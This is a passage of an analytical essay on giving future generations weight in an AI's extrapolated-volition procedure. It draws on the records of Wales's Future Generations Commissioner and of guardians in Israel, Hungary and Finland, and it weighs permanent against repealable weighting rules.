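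Even good limits would let the living take everything above the minimum. Dr. Evil couldn't use his copies to outvote anyone, because the limits don't depend on votes, but he could still use them to claim resources. If the AI owed each of a trillion copies a decent minimum, providing it might use up all the resources available. The designers would therefore have to limit the creation of people as well as protect the people created.

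### Extra weight for the young

Young people will live through more of the future than older people, so some theorists treat them as the nearest available substitutes for the unborn. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey describe proposals to reserve seats in parliament for the young, such as 10% for people under 30. Morocco already reserves 30 seats for people under 40. Part of the argument is that members of parliament tend to be old. Their average age worldwide was 53, about twice the median age Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey give for the world's population.

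That part doesn't carry over to CEV, which already counts every child and baby, so the designers would have to give the young more than equal weight. Suppose half the base is young and each young person counts double. The young then have two thirds of the weight instead of half. If 60% of them favour leaving more for later generations and only 40% of the old do, support rises from 50% to about 53%. A large change in the weights has a small effect unless the generations disagree sharply.

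It isn't clear that younger people would represent future generations better than older people would. Some studies have found that older people discount the future more steeply than younger people, and others have found the reverse. Young people may also favour policies that help within their own lifetimes, such as sea walls, over emissions cuts that mostly help people born later. To someone born in 2200, people aged 20 and 70 today are both distant ancestors. Older people may even judge more impartially between generations, because they have less to gain from any of the options.

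Extrapolation would make age an even worse guide. After the AI had modelled fifty more years of growing up, a 20-year-old would have had as much time to think as a 70-year-old has had now. If the AI could also extend everyone's life by centuries, the old would have nearly as large a stake in the future as the young. The remaining difference would be that they grew up in different decades, which is a weak reason to give one group twice the weight of the other.

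This rule is not circular, because the base contains only people who already exist. But it is easier to manipulate than a base with equal votes. If age is measured from the day a mind begins, a copy made last week is extremely young, so each of Dr. Evil's trillion copies would count twice.

The table sets out how the rules compare, using the figures from the examples.

| Rule | Is it circular? | Can someone gain by creating people? | Share left to the living | Need to guess future values |
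|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count expected people equally | Yes | Yes, even with a credible plan | 9% with 80 billion expected | Very high |
| Count those who would have lived without the AI | No | Only by changing the forecast | 47% if the list ends in 2100 | High |
| Give a guardian a fixed share | No, if its task is fixed beforehand | Not after the snapshot | 70% if the guardian has 30% | Low for a trustee, high for a general spokesperson |
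| Set limits | Mostly not | Not by votes, but by claims on the minimum | All, within the limits | Low |
| Give the young extra weight | No | Yes, before the snapshot | All, but shared unequally | None directly, but the young must resemble later people |

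## What has Wales's Future Generations Commissioner been able to change?

Wales has had a guardian for future generations for ten years, so its record can be compared with the written rules. In 2015 the National Assembly for Wales (now the Senedd, or Welsh Parliament) passed the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, which created the post of Future Generations Commissioner. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker has held it since.

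### What the law asks of public bodies

The Act is built around a "sustainable development principle", which requires public bodies to try to provide for people today in ways that leave later generations able to provide for themselves. The principle applies to 55 bodies, according to the Senedd research service's briefing *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026). These bodies include the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards, fire services and the National Library.

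Each body writes its own objectives, which it must design to contribute as much as possible to seven national goals. The goals are a Wales that is prosperous, resilient (meaning it has healthy ecosystems that can adapt to change), healthier, more equal and globally responsible, and that has cohesive communities and a vibrant culture with a thriving Welsh language. The body must then take all reasonable steps to meet its objectives. Along the way it must take account of long-term needs, how to prevent problems, how one objective affects another, how it could work with others and the importance of involving the public. Officials call these the five ways of working.

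The Act mostly governs how a public body makes decisions, rather than what it decides. A council that wants to sell a playing field for housing must consider the children who will need the field in thirty years, but the Act doesn't require the council to keep it. Each body also chooses the objectives that others will judge it by, so a cautious one can set easy targets.

### A guardian without a vote

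The National Assembly for Wales required the Commissioner to act as "guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs". Minnis's briefing shortens this to a guardian of their "interests", which is slightly different. Guarding their interests requires working out what would be good for people in 2100, while guarding their ability to meet their needs leaves more of that to them. Dennis Thompson's trustee would similarly protect later citizens' capacity to decide without guessing how they will use it. In practice, the seven goals fill in much of what the Assembly's wording leaves open.

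Welsh ministers appoint the Commissioner after consulting a Senedd committee. The term is seven years, longer than the Senedd's own, and ministers can dismiss a Commissioner only if they are satisfied that the person is unfit for the job, or unable or unwilling to do it. But ministers also decide how much money the office gets and on what conditions, and they must approve the number of staff. Since the ministers are one of the 55 public bodies, the office gets its income from an institution it is supposed to review.

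Most of the Commissioner's work is advice, research and encouragement, which public bodies are free to ignore. The Commissioner's strongest power, under section 20 of the Act, is to review how well a public body is safeguarding future generations. The body must hand over relevant information unless another law forbids it. The Commissioner then publishes a report, and the body must take "all reasonable steps" to follow any recommendations in it.

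Under section 22, a public body need not follow the Commissioner's recommendation if it is satisfied that it has good reason not to, or if it decides on a different course of action on the same subject. It must publish a response either way, and the response must explain any refusal. For example, if the Commissioner recommended that a health board spend more on helping people to stop smoking, the board could lawfully expand cancer screening instead, as long as it published its reasons.

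This qualified duty covers only recommendations from a section 20 review. The Commissioner also publishes a large report before each Senedd election, but public bodies only have to take it into account when they set their objectives.

The Commissioner can't veto or delay a law. In the terms used for the extrapolation, the office doesn't give future people direct weight, because it has no share of any decision, unlike a guardian with a fixed share of the vote. The Commissioner can only give living people reasons to change their minds and, after a review, require them to explain why if they don't.

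Howe conducted two section 20 reviews in seven years, and Walker had conducted none by March 2026, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's report on the Act's first decade. Howe's second review examined how the Welsh Government itself was carrying out the Act, according to the office's page *Section 20 Review*. *A government fit for future generations* (2022), the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' summary of that review, reported significant progress and a shift away from short-term thinking. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee that it was unclear whether the reviews had led to any change. Howe said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get a public body to act, which is plausible but hard to check.

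### The road that Wales did not build

The decision people most often connect with the Act is the rejection of a motorway. The M4 is the busiest road in Wales, and traffic regularly backs up near Newport. The Welsh Government proposed a new 23-kilometre, six-lane section south of the city. It would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a historic landscape of drainage channels with protected wildlife.

A public inquiry sat for 83 days between February 2017 and March 2018. The government called 23 expert witnesses, and 47 other parties gave evidence. In *Summary Proof of Evidence*, Howe (2017) argued that the road was not in the best interests of future generations and that other ways of spending £1 billion would benefit them more. She also thought ministers had not properly followed the five ways of working, and that the scheme did too little for the seven goals.

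The government had appointed Howe as commissioner, but at the inquiry into the M4 relief road it had to argue against her. Its barrister, Morag Ellis, said that ministers would have to trade off different kinds of well-being against one another. BBC News reported in *M4 plan could set dangerous precedent, says commissioner* that Howe replied that ministers were misinterpreting their own legislation. Clark (2018), in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*, reported that the government's closing submission called her suggestion that the road conflicted with the Act "wholly unwarranted".

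Ellis had a point. The government's equality assessment predicted that the road would have moderate benefits for tackling deprivation and for lone parents, and that leaving the M4 much as it was would do moderate harm. The road would also have damaged the Levels. On those findings, it would have advanced one of the Act's goals, a more equal Wales, and set back another, a resilient Wales. But if Howe was right that the same money could do more good elsewhere, the conflict came from the choice of project, and a better project might have served both goals.

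The Act may also have reached the inquiry too late to do much. Caer Smyth, in *‘You can’t legislate for a culture change’*, lists its arrival late in the scheme among the obstacles it faced. Smyth quotes a coordinator at Natural Resources Wales, the environmental regulator and one of the main objectors. The agency concentrated on very specific advice because the older laws required it. The coordinator had included something about the wider ecosystem in the evidence but was nervous about being questioned on it, because the new legislation was untested.

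The inspector, Bill Wadrup, found a "compelling case" for the road, according to BBC News' *M4 relief road*, and recommended that it go ahead. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, had the power to decide, and he rejected the road on 4 June 2019. His decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport* (2019), gives two separate reasons.

The first reason was that the cabinet had decided five weeks earlier not to pay for the road, given its cost and the other demands on the capital budget. The inspector had assumed that the money was available. Without it, the road would bring no benefits in the foreseeable future, and owners of land the government planned to buy would face years of uncertainty. The second reason was the environmental harm to the Gwent Levels. Drakeford wrote that he gave this harm more weight than the inspector did, and so would have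 refused even if the road were likely to be built.

He named the Act once in his reasons, near the end, where he checked that refusal would not break various laws. He concluded that refusal would not breach the Act, which did not require him to approve a road that was not going to be built. He did not say that it required him to refuse. The letter also lists the government's well-being objectives, which the Act requires ministers to set, among the matters he considered.

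Drakeford also told the Assembly that day, in remarks that Smyth reproduces, that he had read the Commissioner's evidence carefully but thought some balancing between the goals was inevitable. He did not disagree with the inspector's view that the government had represented the Act fairly at the inquiry. Howe got the result she wanted, but the First Minister sided with her opponents about what the law means. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019) welcomed a "brave decision". *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (Clark, 2019) reports that she arranged a meeting with the government later that month about their differing interpretations.

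Drakeford could have given both of his reasons for refusing the road if the Act had never existed, since ministers could always refuse a road because it cost too much or harmed wildlife. *Future generations law ‘lacks teeth and funding’* (Haines, 2025) reports that the economist Calvin Jones wondered whether Drakeford had avoided basing the refusal on the Act because that would have exposed it to a legal challenge. This is a guess about motives, and the letter would look the same if Jones were wrong. The Act and Howe's evidence may have made it politically easier to put the wetlands first. The documents show that Drakeford considered her argument, but they don't show that it decided the matter.

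Walker gives the Act more credit. In October 2026 he said that Wales had turned the road down "for good reason" and that the Act had helped to protect vital habitats (Emily Price, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). The road was under discussion again because Mark Hooper, deputy transport minister in the Plaid Cymru government that took office after the May 2026 election, was about to announce his priorities for the M4. In June, Hooper had said that the government would look at "all other road options" around Newport, including closing junctions, with public transport as the main answer. Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" and said any new plan must pass "the future generations test".

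However, there is no agreed test that a plan must pass. Howe and the government disagreed about whether a project may sacrifice one goal for another, and the First Minister's 2019 opinion doesn't bind his successors. So if a Commissioner says that a plan fails, ministers can reply that it passes because they have balanced the goals.

### After ten years

In April 2025 the Act's two official watchdogs reported on its first decade. Walker's Future Generations Report made 50 recommendations. He told the Senedd committee that public bodies were getting better at applying the Act but that Wales was not on track to achieve its seven goals. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, reached a similar view in *No Time to Lose*. He found that the Act was changing conversations and affecting day-to-day decisions, but that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit thought and that it was not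 producing the intended "system-wide change". He said the health service in particular had some way to go.

The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee also found mixed results when it reported in March 2026. It heard from nearly 350 members of the public, few of whom knew much about the Act. They liked its aims once someone had explained them, but many said that councils ignored their views on anything important. One complained of being listened to only about minor matters, such as which benches to put in a park. Research by Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University supported these complaints, with evidence that public bodies had made only simple changes, or none, to how they involved people. The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which a body adopts the Act's vocabulary without changing what it does.

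It is hard to say how different Wales would be without the Act. The pandemic, Brexit and the rise in living costs all came within the same decade, and several witnesses, including Howe, said that nobody could trace particular decisions to the Act with certainty, though Jones found it difficult to imagine Drakeford's government introducing a default speed limit of 20 miles an hour without it. The Auditor General can't settle the question, because the law lets him examine how bodies set their objectives and take steps to meet them, but not the wider results. The evidence is therefore much better about procedures than about effects on future generations.

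The government's clearest refusal was over preventive spending, which is money spent now to stop a problem arising or getting worse. Walker had asked the government to set aside a protected sum for it that would grow over time. The Auditor General suggested accompanying measures, such as finding out how much public bodies already spend on prevention and learning from other countries. The government rejected both recommendations. It said that ring-fencing money would limit public bodies' control over their own budgets, and that it couldn't separate preventive spending from the rest because prevention should influence every decision.

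The first reason is a serious objection to Walker's proposal but barely applies to the Auditor General's, which did not depend on ring-fencing. The committee rejected the second reason and asked the next government to reconsider. A principle that applies to everything is also very hard to audit, since a body can always say that it had prevention in mind.

The committee endorsed nine recommendations from the two reports. The government rejected the two on prevention, accepted six "in principle" and promised to consider the ninth, a review of the Act with a public dialogue. It said it could not commit a future government to an evaluation, so the decision would have to wait until after the May 2026 election. This is the normal constitutional position, but it shows that elections can delay even a review of a law meant to make governments look beyond the next election.

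### Should the Commissioner be able to go to court?

Several witnesses told the committee that the Act lacks strong means of enforcement. Anyone who thinks a public body has broken it must seek judicial review, in which a judge considers whether a decision was lawful. A claimant first needs the court's permission. Walker wrote in 2025 that, as he understood it, none of the very few people who had tried this had got permission. If so, no court has held a full hearing on what the Act's duties require.

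Smyth, a law lecturer, told the committee that some of the duties might still be enforceable, including the duty to take account of the five ways of working. These duties concern procedure, so a court could ask whether ministers had considered the long term, but would be much less willing to ask whether they had given it enough weight. If Drakeford had approved the motorway, somebody might have argued that he had not followed the required steps. When such a case succeeds, the government usually has to take the decision again, and it may well reach the same answer.

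The committee proposed that the next government strengthen accountability under the Act and consider letting the Commissioner bring legal challenges against decisions that conflict with the Act's goals or principles. This would solve a practical problem, because judicial review is expensive and few private citizens have an obvious personal stake in effects as distant as 2100. It would not change the duties, so the Commissioner might lose in court, and the ruling might establish that the Act requires less than its supporters had hoped, though it would still settle some of the questions left open in 2019.

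People who know the office well were wary of giving it much more power. Howe, the Auditor General and Jane Davidson, the former minister who championed the original idea, all preferred encouragement to stronger enforcement. Jones reported that both Commissioners had been reluctant to name and shame public bodies, because bodies that fear an auditor start ticking boxes. Two academics pointed to Israel, where a commissioner could delay legislation and politicians abolished the post after one term. Howe did want one new power, to apply to the courts when a body fails to comply with a section 20 review. The committee found opinion fairly evenly split and favoured gradual change, because too much power might damage the Commissioner's relationship with the bodies that ask for advice.

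Money may limit the office more than the law does. The office has about £1.6 million a year to influence a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, or around 5p for every £1,000. Jones called this "laughable" and proposed a 0.1% levy on the public bodies, which would raise about £30 million. He also pointed out that a government could hobble the office just by ending its funding.

Section 20 reviews are expensive, and the office used to save up for them. Walker told the committee that a change in accounting rules now prevents him from holding reserves, so he would have to ask ministers to pay for a review, even one that examines ministers. The committee called this "unacceptable" and wanted a solution before the election. For the longer term, it asked the next government to consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the Commissioner. It suggested changing the law by early 2029, in time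 for Walker's successor.

The Labour government of the time saw little need for new powers. Jane Hutt, the minister responsible, said it had been an "intentional policy choice" not to give people legally enforceable rights under the Act, whose purpose was to promote better decisions. Her officials confirmed that they had not considered other witnesses' proposals for stronger enforcement. Hutt accepted that a future evaluation could look at these proposals, and that the funding of reviews might need adjusting.

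The Plaid Cymru government is now responsible for these questions. The committee asked it to carry out a rapid review of the Act and produce draft findings by June 2027. When Minnis described the office in June 2026, ministers still appointed the Commissioner, whose powers were the same as in 2015.

### A pause on data centres

In his latest campaign, in November 2026, Walker called on the Welsh Government to stop approving new data centres for artificial intelligence until it had published national guidance. Stephen Price, in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, reports that Walker welcomed responsible investment in AI but worried about demands on energy and water. He wanted the guidance to explain how the Act applies to data centres. He also asked for public assessments of their effects, including the combined effect of many centres, which approving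 sites one at a time can easily miss.

The government replied that it was preparing a planning policy for data centres and would publish an update before the end of the year. Until then, it said, proposals would go through the existing planning system. It did not offer a pause, and Walker couldn't impose one. He could bring long-term drawbacks into a debate that, in his view, had been mostly about jobs and growth, and ask ministers how they were applying their own law.

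### How the Commissioner learns what future people need

Walker supported his call with an opinion poll in which 66% of people in Wales said they were concerned about the effect of AI data centres on natural resources. He also met school pupils that week. Elin, 14, worried about water, electricity and ecosystems, and Hannah, 15, wanted building to stop until the government had done more research. The pupils and the adults in the poll are all living people with opinions formed in 2026, although a 14-year-old may well live to see 2100. The Senedd committee similarly thanked the children in its focus groups for representing the views of future generations.

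The law gives the Commissioner two other sources. After each Senedd election, ministers must publish a report predicting trends in the economy, society, the environment and culture, which the Commissioner must take into account. Ministers had produced two by June 2026, in 2017 and 2021. Before writing the pre-election report, the Commissioner must also consult public bodies, charities, businesses, trade unions and representatives of residents in every part of Wales. An advisory panel includes the commissioners for children, for older people and for the Welsh language. Trends can show that Wales will probably be hotter or have an older population in 2060, but not what people will care about then, and everyone the Commissioner must consult is alive today.

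The seven goals supply the rest. A national consultation in 2014, "The Wales We Want", helped shape the Act, and Walker would like to repeat the exercise with people imagining Wales in 2100. Some of the goals, such as good health, are safe guesses about anyone's needs. Another goal is a thriving Welsh language, but the choice that living people make about the language will help form their descendants' opinion of it. If it is still thriving in 2100, the people who grew up speaking it will probably be glad that somebody protected it, whereas if it has died out, many of their counterparts may hardly miss it.

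Howe and Walker have therefore spoken for future people by holding today's institutions to aims that living people chose on their behalf. Those aims can at least be corrected, because the Senedd can amend the goals or repeal the whole Act, and people born after 2015 will have a say in that once they are old enough to vote.

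## What do guardians of future generations in other countries teach about an extrapolation?

The Welsh Commissioner can advise public bodies and make them explain themselves, but can't delay a decision. Israel and Hungary each created a guardian that could delay decisions, and each guardian lost its independence or its office within about five years. Finland gave a parliamentary committee very little formal power, and the committee has lasted for more than thirty years.

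### Israel's power to take time

In March 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, amended the law on its own procedures to create a Commissioner for Future Generations. It did so because, according to the explanatory notes (reproduced in translation in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations*, 2016), politicians sometimes solve their voters' current problems and leave the consequences to "another government or another Knesset". Shlomo Shoham, a former judge who had advised the Knesset's constitution committee, took the post for a five-year term.

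Knesset staff had to send Shoham every bill. If he thought one mattered to future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him and give him reasonable time to collect data and write an opinion. A summary of the opinion then went to the whole parliament with the bill. He could also demand documents from ministries, local councils and state companies, but a minister could withhold anything that might endanger security, foreign relations or public safety.

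Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, regard the right to reasonable time as equivalent to a suspensive veto, which is a power to delay a decision but not stop it. The right mattered most for bills that affected the budget and had to pass quickly. It isn't clear from the English translation whether the Commissioner or the committee's chairman decided how much time was reasonable.

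Shoham rarely used this power. He wrote that anyone who introduced delays risked antagonising all sides, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). When he did use it, he worked behind the scenes. For example, he informally threatened the government with a delay to speed up a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools. With at most four staff, he launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded, though some of those would probably have succeeded without him.

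His term ended in 2006. The law required the Speaker to appoint a successor at least thirty days earlier if at all possible, but the post stayed empty until it was formally abolished in 2010. According to a research paper that Naama Teschner wrote for the Knesset, quoted by the Foundation, this was because members objected to the cost and felt that the Commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that it had failed to separate supplying facts from deciding what was morally good, which was the members' own job. The office cost about €400,000 a year, so the complaint about authority is the more convincing explanation.

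### Hungary's ombudsman

Hungary's parliament voted almost unanimously in late 2007 to create an Ombudsman for Future Generations, after a long campaign by an environmental group and two failed attempts. To get enough votes, supporters had to narrow the job from justice between generations to the environment. Parliament elected Sándor Fülöp to a six-year term in May 2008, and only a two-thirds majority could remove him.

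Fülöp had stronger powers than Shoham. He could investigate citizens' complaints, go to the Constitutional Court, and suspend official measures that harmed the environment, pending a legal review. He had about 35 staff, most of them lawyers, and opened 271 investigations in his first 18 months. Early on, he stopped a change to a Budapest district's plan that would have covered more of its soil with buildings and paving.

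In 2010 Viktor Orbán's coalition won two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution. In 2012 the ombudsman became a deputy to a general Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. Fülöp resigned that September. Rose and Hoffmann attribute his resignation mainly to the loss of independence, but add that he had clashed with a wealthy supporter of the government.

The official reason, according to Bandi's *The Hungarian Ombudsman for Future Generations*, was that the drafters of the constitution disliked having several strong, specialised ombudsmen and preferred one office with deputies. They demoted the ombudsman for national minorities in the same way. This suggests that the government wasn't aiming only at the guardian of future generations, though it may well have disliked all its independent critics.

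Bandi held the reduced post from 2017, so he had an interest in defending it. He emphasises that the new constitution mentions future generations by name and that parliament still elects deputies by a two-thirds vote. The constitution did give future generations a firmer place, but their ombudsman lost the power to act alone at the same time. A deputy who thinks a law harms future generations now has to persuade the Commissioner to take it to the Constitutional Court.

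### Finland's committee

In 1992 Finland's parliament told the government to submit a report on the country's future, and the next year it set up a temporary committee to write a reply. Parliament made this committee, the Committee for the Future, permanent in 2000. According to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*, its main task is still to prepare parliament's response to a report that each government issues at least once a term.

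The committee has seventeen members of parliament, drawn from all parties. They meet twice a week in private. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a survey of bodies that assess technology for parliaments, says this privacy makes them freer to look for common ground. The committee advises on legislation but doesn't take part directly in making it. It can propose resolutions that bind the government if the whole parliament adopts them, but its response usually comes so late in the term that the government has little time to act.

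Rose and Hoffmann judge the Committee for the Future's influence on legislation to be indirect and rather weak, although two long-serving members later became prime minister. Tiihonen (2011), in *Revamping the Work of the Committee for the Future*, which the committee published, called its powers adequate and advised against changing its character. Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025), in *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?*, compared members' speeches before, during and after their time on the committee and found a statistically significant effect on how much they focused on the future, though this doesn't show that members became more willing to vote for sacrifices.

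The committee isn't quite a guardian, because its members are politicians who answer to present voters. It encourages living people to think further ahead, which gives future people more indirect weight but no direct weight.

### An envoy on hold

The United Nations has taken a more cautious step. In September 2024 its members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The declaration only takes note of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint a special envoy for future generations, according to the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page that tracks what the organisation has done about the proposal. Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* overstated this by reporting that the declaration recommended the appointment.

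UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Special Envoy for Future Generations in 2021, and the UN announced on 7 October 2024 that he would go ahead. United Nations University expected an appointment "quite soon", and the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) already discussed candidates. Officials then prepared a job description and a budget, but in December 2025 the UN described the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of internal reforms and a shortage of money. Welsh press reports differ on whether the UN has created the post or only proposed it. Price's *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* (2026) accurately describes it as "proposed".

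The envoy would have had no power over any government, since the job was to help countries carry out the declaration. Even so, states were more willing to agree on the declaration than to pay for an envoy.

### Do stronger powers shorten a guardian's life?

Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, compared eight independent guardians, leaving out Finland's committee. He gave each one a point for every formal feature that could help it influence policy, such as a right to propose laws or access to parliament, up to 21 points. The two highest-scoring offices, Hungary's original ombudsman (19) and Israel's Commissioner (15), no longer exist, while Hungary's present deputy (13) and the Welsh Commissioner (12) do.

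Weak guardians ended too, so the pattern is less clear than it looks. France's council, which scored only 6, lasted from 1993 to 1995. Its president resigned in protest at nuclear weapons tests, and the government never filled the positions again. The British government closed its Sustainable Development Commission in 2011, citing budget cuts. Malta's guardian survived, but it had so little money at first that its members resigned. The government then increased its budget. Rose concludes that guardians last best if they are neither very strong nor very weak and if they and the politicians depend on each other to some extent.

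Eight cases are too few to establish much. Rose counts three of the guardians as strong, and two of those ended, compared with two of the five weak ones. If strength made no difference and four of the eight had ended at random, there would be a 50% chance that at least two of the strong ones ended. The chance that the two highest scorers would both have ended is lower, about 21%, but still too high to rule out luck.

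Other explanations also fit. All four guardians ended around the time of a change of government. Orbán's coalition had the votes to absorb a weak ombudsman as easily as a strong one, and Shoham lost his office despite hardly using his strongest power. But research on parliamentary committees points in the same direction as Rose's. *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2023) counts bodies broadly similar to Finland's in ten countries and suggests that they may disappear quickly or stay weak, because a body that gains power usually threatens other people in parliament.

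How long an institution lasts also doesn't show how useful it is. Shoham may have changed more laws in five years than Finland's committee has in thirty.

Still, these offices are insecure. The four guardians that ended had lasted 5.5 years on average, and by the end of 2023 the four survivors had lasted about 15. Four therefore ended in roughly 82 combined years of service, or about one in twenty each year. If that rate continued, a guardian created today would have about an 8% chance of lasting 50 years, so it would probably be gone before most of the people it was meant to protect were born.

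### What the guardians actually spoke for

None of these guardians tried to find out what people in 2100 would believe. Shoham tried to leave future people as many choices as possible, because he thought it wasn't his place to define their interests in detail. He opposed decisions that would severely limit what they could do, and paid special attention to drinking water, food production and air quality. This is close to Dennis Thompson's idea of a trustee who protects later citizens' capacity to decide. The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss, whom Bandi cites, recommends a similar approach because we can't predict what later generations will value.

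Fülöp had less to define because his mandate covered mainly the environment. His office argued that protecting the environment for living people largely overlaps with representing future generations. Shoham similarly agreed to speak for living children as well as the unborn, which made the two groups seem less opposed.

That was sensible politics, because a guardian who seems to take things away from voters will make enemies. But it means the guardians' records provide the least evidence about the cases where direct weight would matter most. If clean air is good for everyone, a well-informed living majority might choose it without a guardian. A guardian who looked mainly for shared interests would have little to say if the living simply wanted a larger share for themselves.

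If future people were included in the extrapolation base, the AI would have to predict their values as well as their needs, which is more than these guardians attempted. The guardians' experience provides no evidence that anyone can do this well. It provides some support for a narrower role, in which a guardian protects basic needs and keeps choices open. People can still dispute how that role is carried out, as the Knesset member's complaint shows, because somebody has to decide which choices are worth keeping.

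### A guardian that nobody can dismiss

All of these guardians got their authority from living people, who could take it back. A simple majority could have amended Shoham's law at any time, and in the end politicians only had to leave the post empty. Fülöp had much stronger legal protection, but it failed as soon as one coalition had enough seats to override it.

An AI with a fixed weighting rule would not have this weakness. If its designers gave a guardian 30% of the decision and the AI reliably followed the rule, the living could not leave the position vacant, cut its budget, or withdraw the guardian's share just because it had become inconvenient.

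It might be harder to persuade people to accept such a rule. Some philosophers argue that the short-sightedness that makes a strong guardian necessary would also stop a society from creating one. Rose answers that Israel and Hungary both created one when their economies were doing badly. But the politicians who voted for these guardians could expect to get rid of them later if they caused too much trouble. People asked to agree to a permanent share would have no such way out, so the votes in Israel and Hungary are weak evidence that they would agree.

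CEV in its original form wouldn't make the share permanent anyway, because the living could choose to replace the procedure, including the weighting rule. Future people's guardian would then be almost as insecure as Shoham was. To avoid this, the designers would have to prevent the living from changing the rule, and then nobody could correct it if it was wrong.

A public guardian's mistake is usually easier to correct than an AI's. The Knesset could still pass a law that Shoham had delayed, and Hungary could make its ombudsman independent again. Some public decisions do have permanent effects, such as the extinction of a species that a guardian failed to protect. But an AI that acted once on a mistaken extrapolation could make far more permanent changes, including to who is born, before anyone noticed.

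How much this danger matters depends on who could repeal the rule. Yudkowsky guessed that there was a 30% chance that built-in rights would be a mistake. If the same chance applies to this rule, and a good rule is worth 1 while a mistaken one does harm h, then a permanent rule has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3h.

If people can repeal the rule before it has had much effect, and would repeal a mistaken rule 90% of the time and a good one 20% of the time, the average value becomes 0.56 − 0.03h. A repealable rule is then better than a permanent one whenever a mistaken rule would do more than about half as much harm as a good rule would do good.

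A selfish living majority would be worse judges. If they repealed a good rule 80% of the time, a repealable rule's average value would be only 0.14 − 0.03h, and a permanent rule would be better unless a mistaken rule did more than about twice as much harm as a good rule does good. So the designers could let only people born after the snapshot, whom the rule is supposed to protect, repeal it. But by then the AI might have shaped their opinion of the rule.

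### Politicians and extrapolated people

A defender of CEV could object that all this evidence comes from ordinary politics and doesn't show what Israelis or Hungarians would want if their volitions were extrapolated. Knesset members resented an outsider who interfered in their work, and Orbán's coalition was reorganising the state. After fifty years of reflection, the same politicians might have been ashamed of getting rid of their guardians.

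This is a good objection to any direct prediction from the guardians' fate. Rose, drawing on the political scientist Michael MacKenzie, lists four sources of short-sightedness in democracies, and extrapolation would affect each differently. Politicians need quick results to win re-election, and interest groups lobby for short-term gains. Neither pressure would much affect an extrapolation that worked as intended. Voters also tend to prefer benefits that come soon, but reflection might weaken that preference.

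The objection also supports the case for indirect weight. Many people support a guardian in principle but resent it when it blocks something they want. In an extrapolation, some of them would presumably choose the principle over what they want. If enough did, living people might, without a guardian, protect future people more reliably than any parliament has.

The fourth source of short-sightedness is that future people have no voice in the decision, and the living can't change that by reflecting, however wise it makes them.
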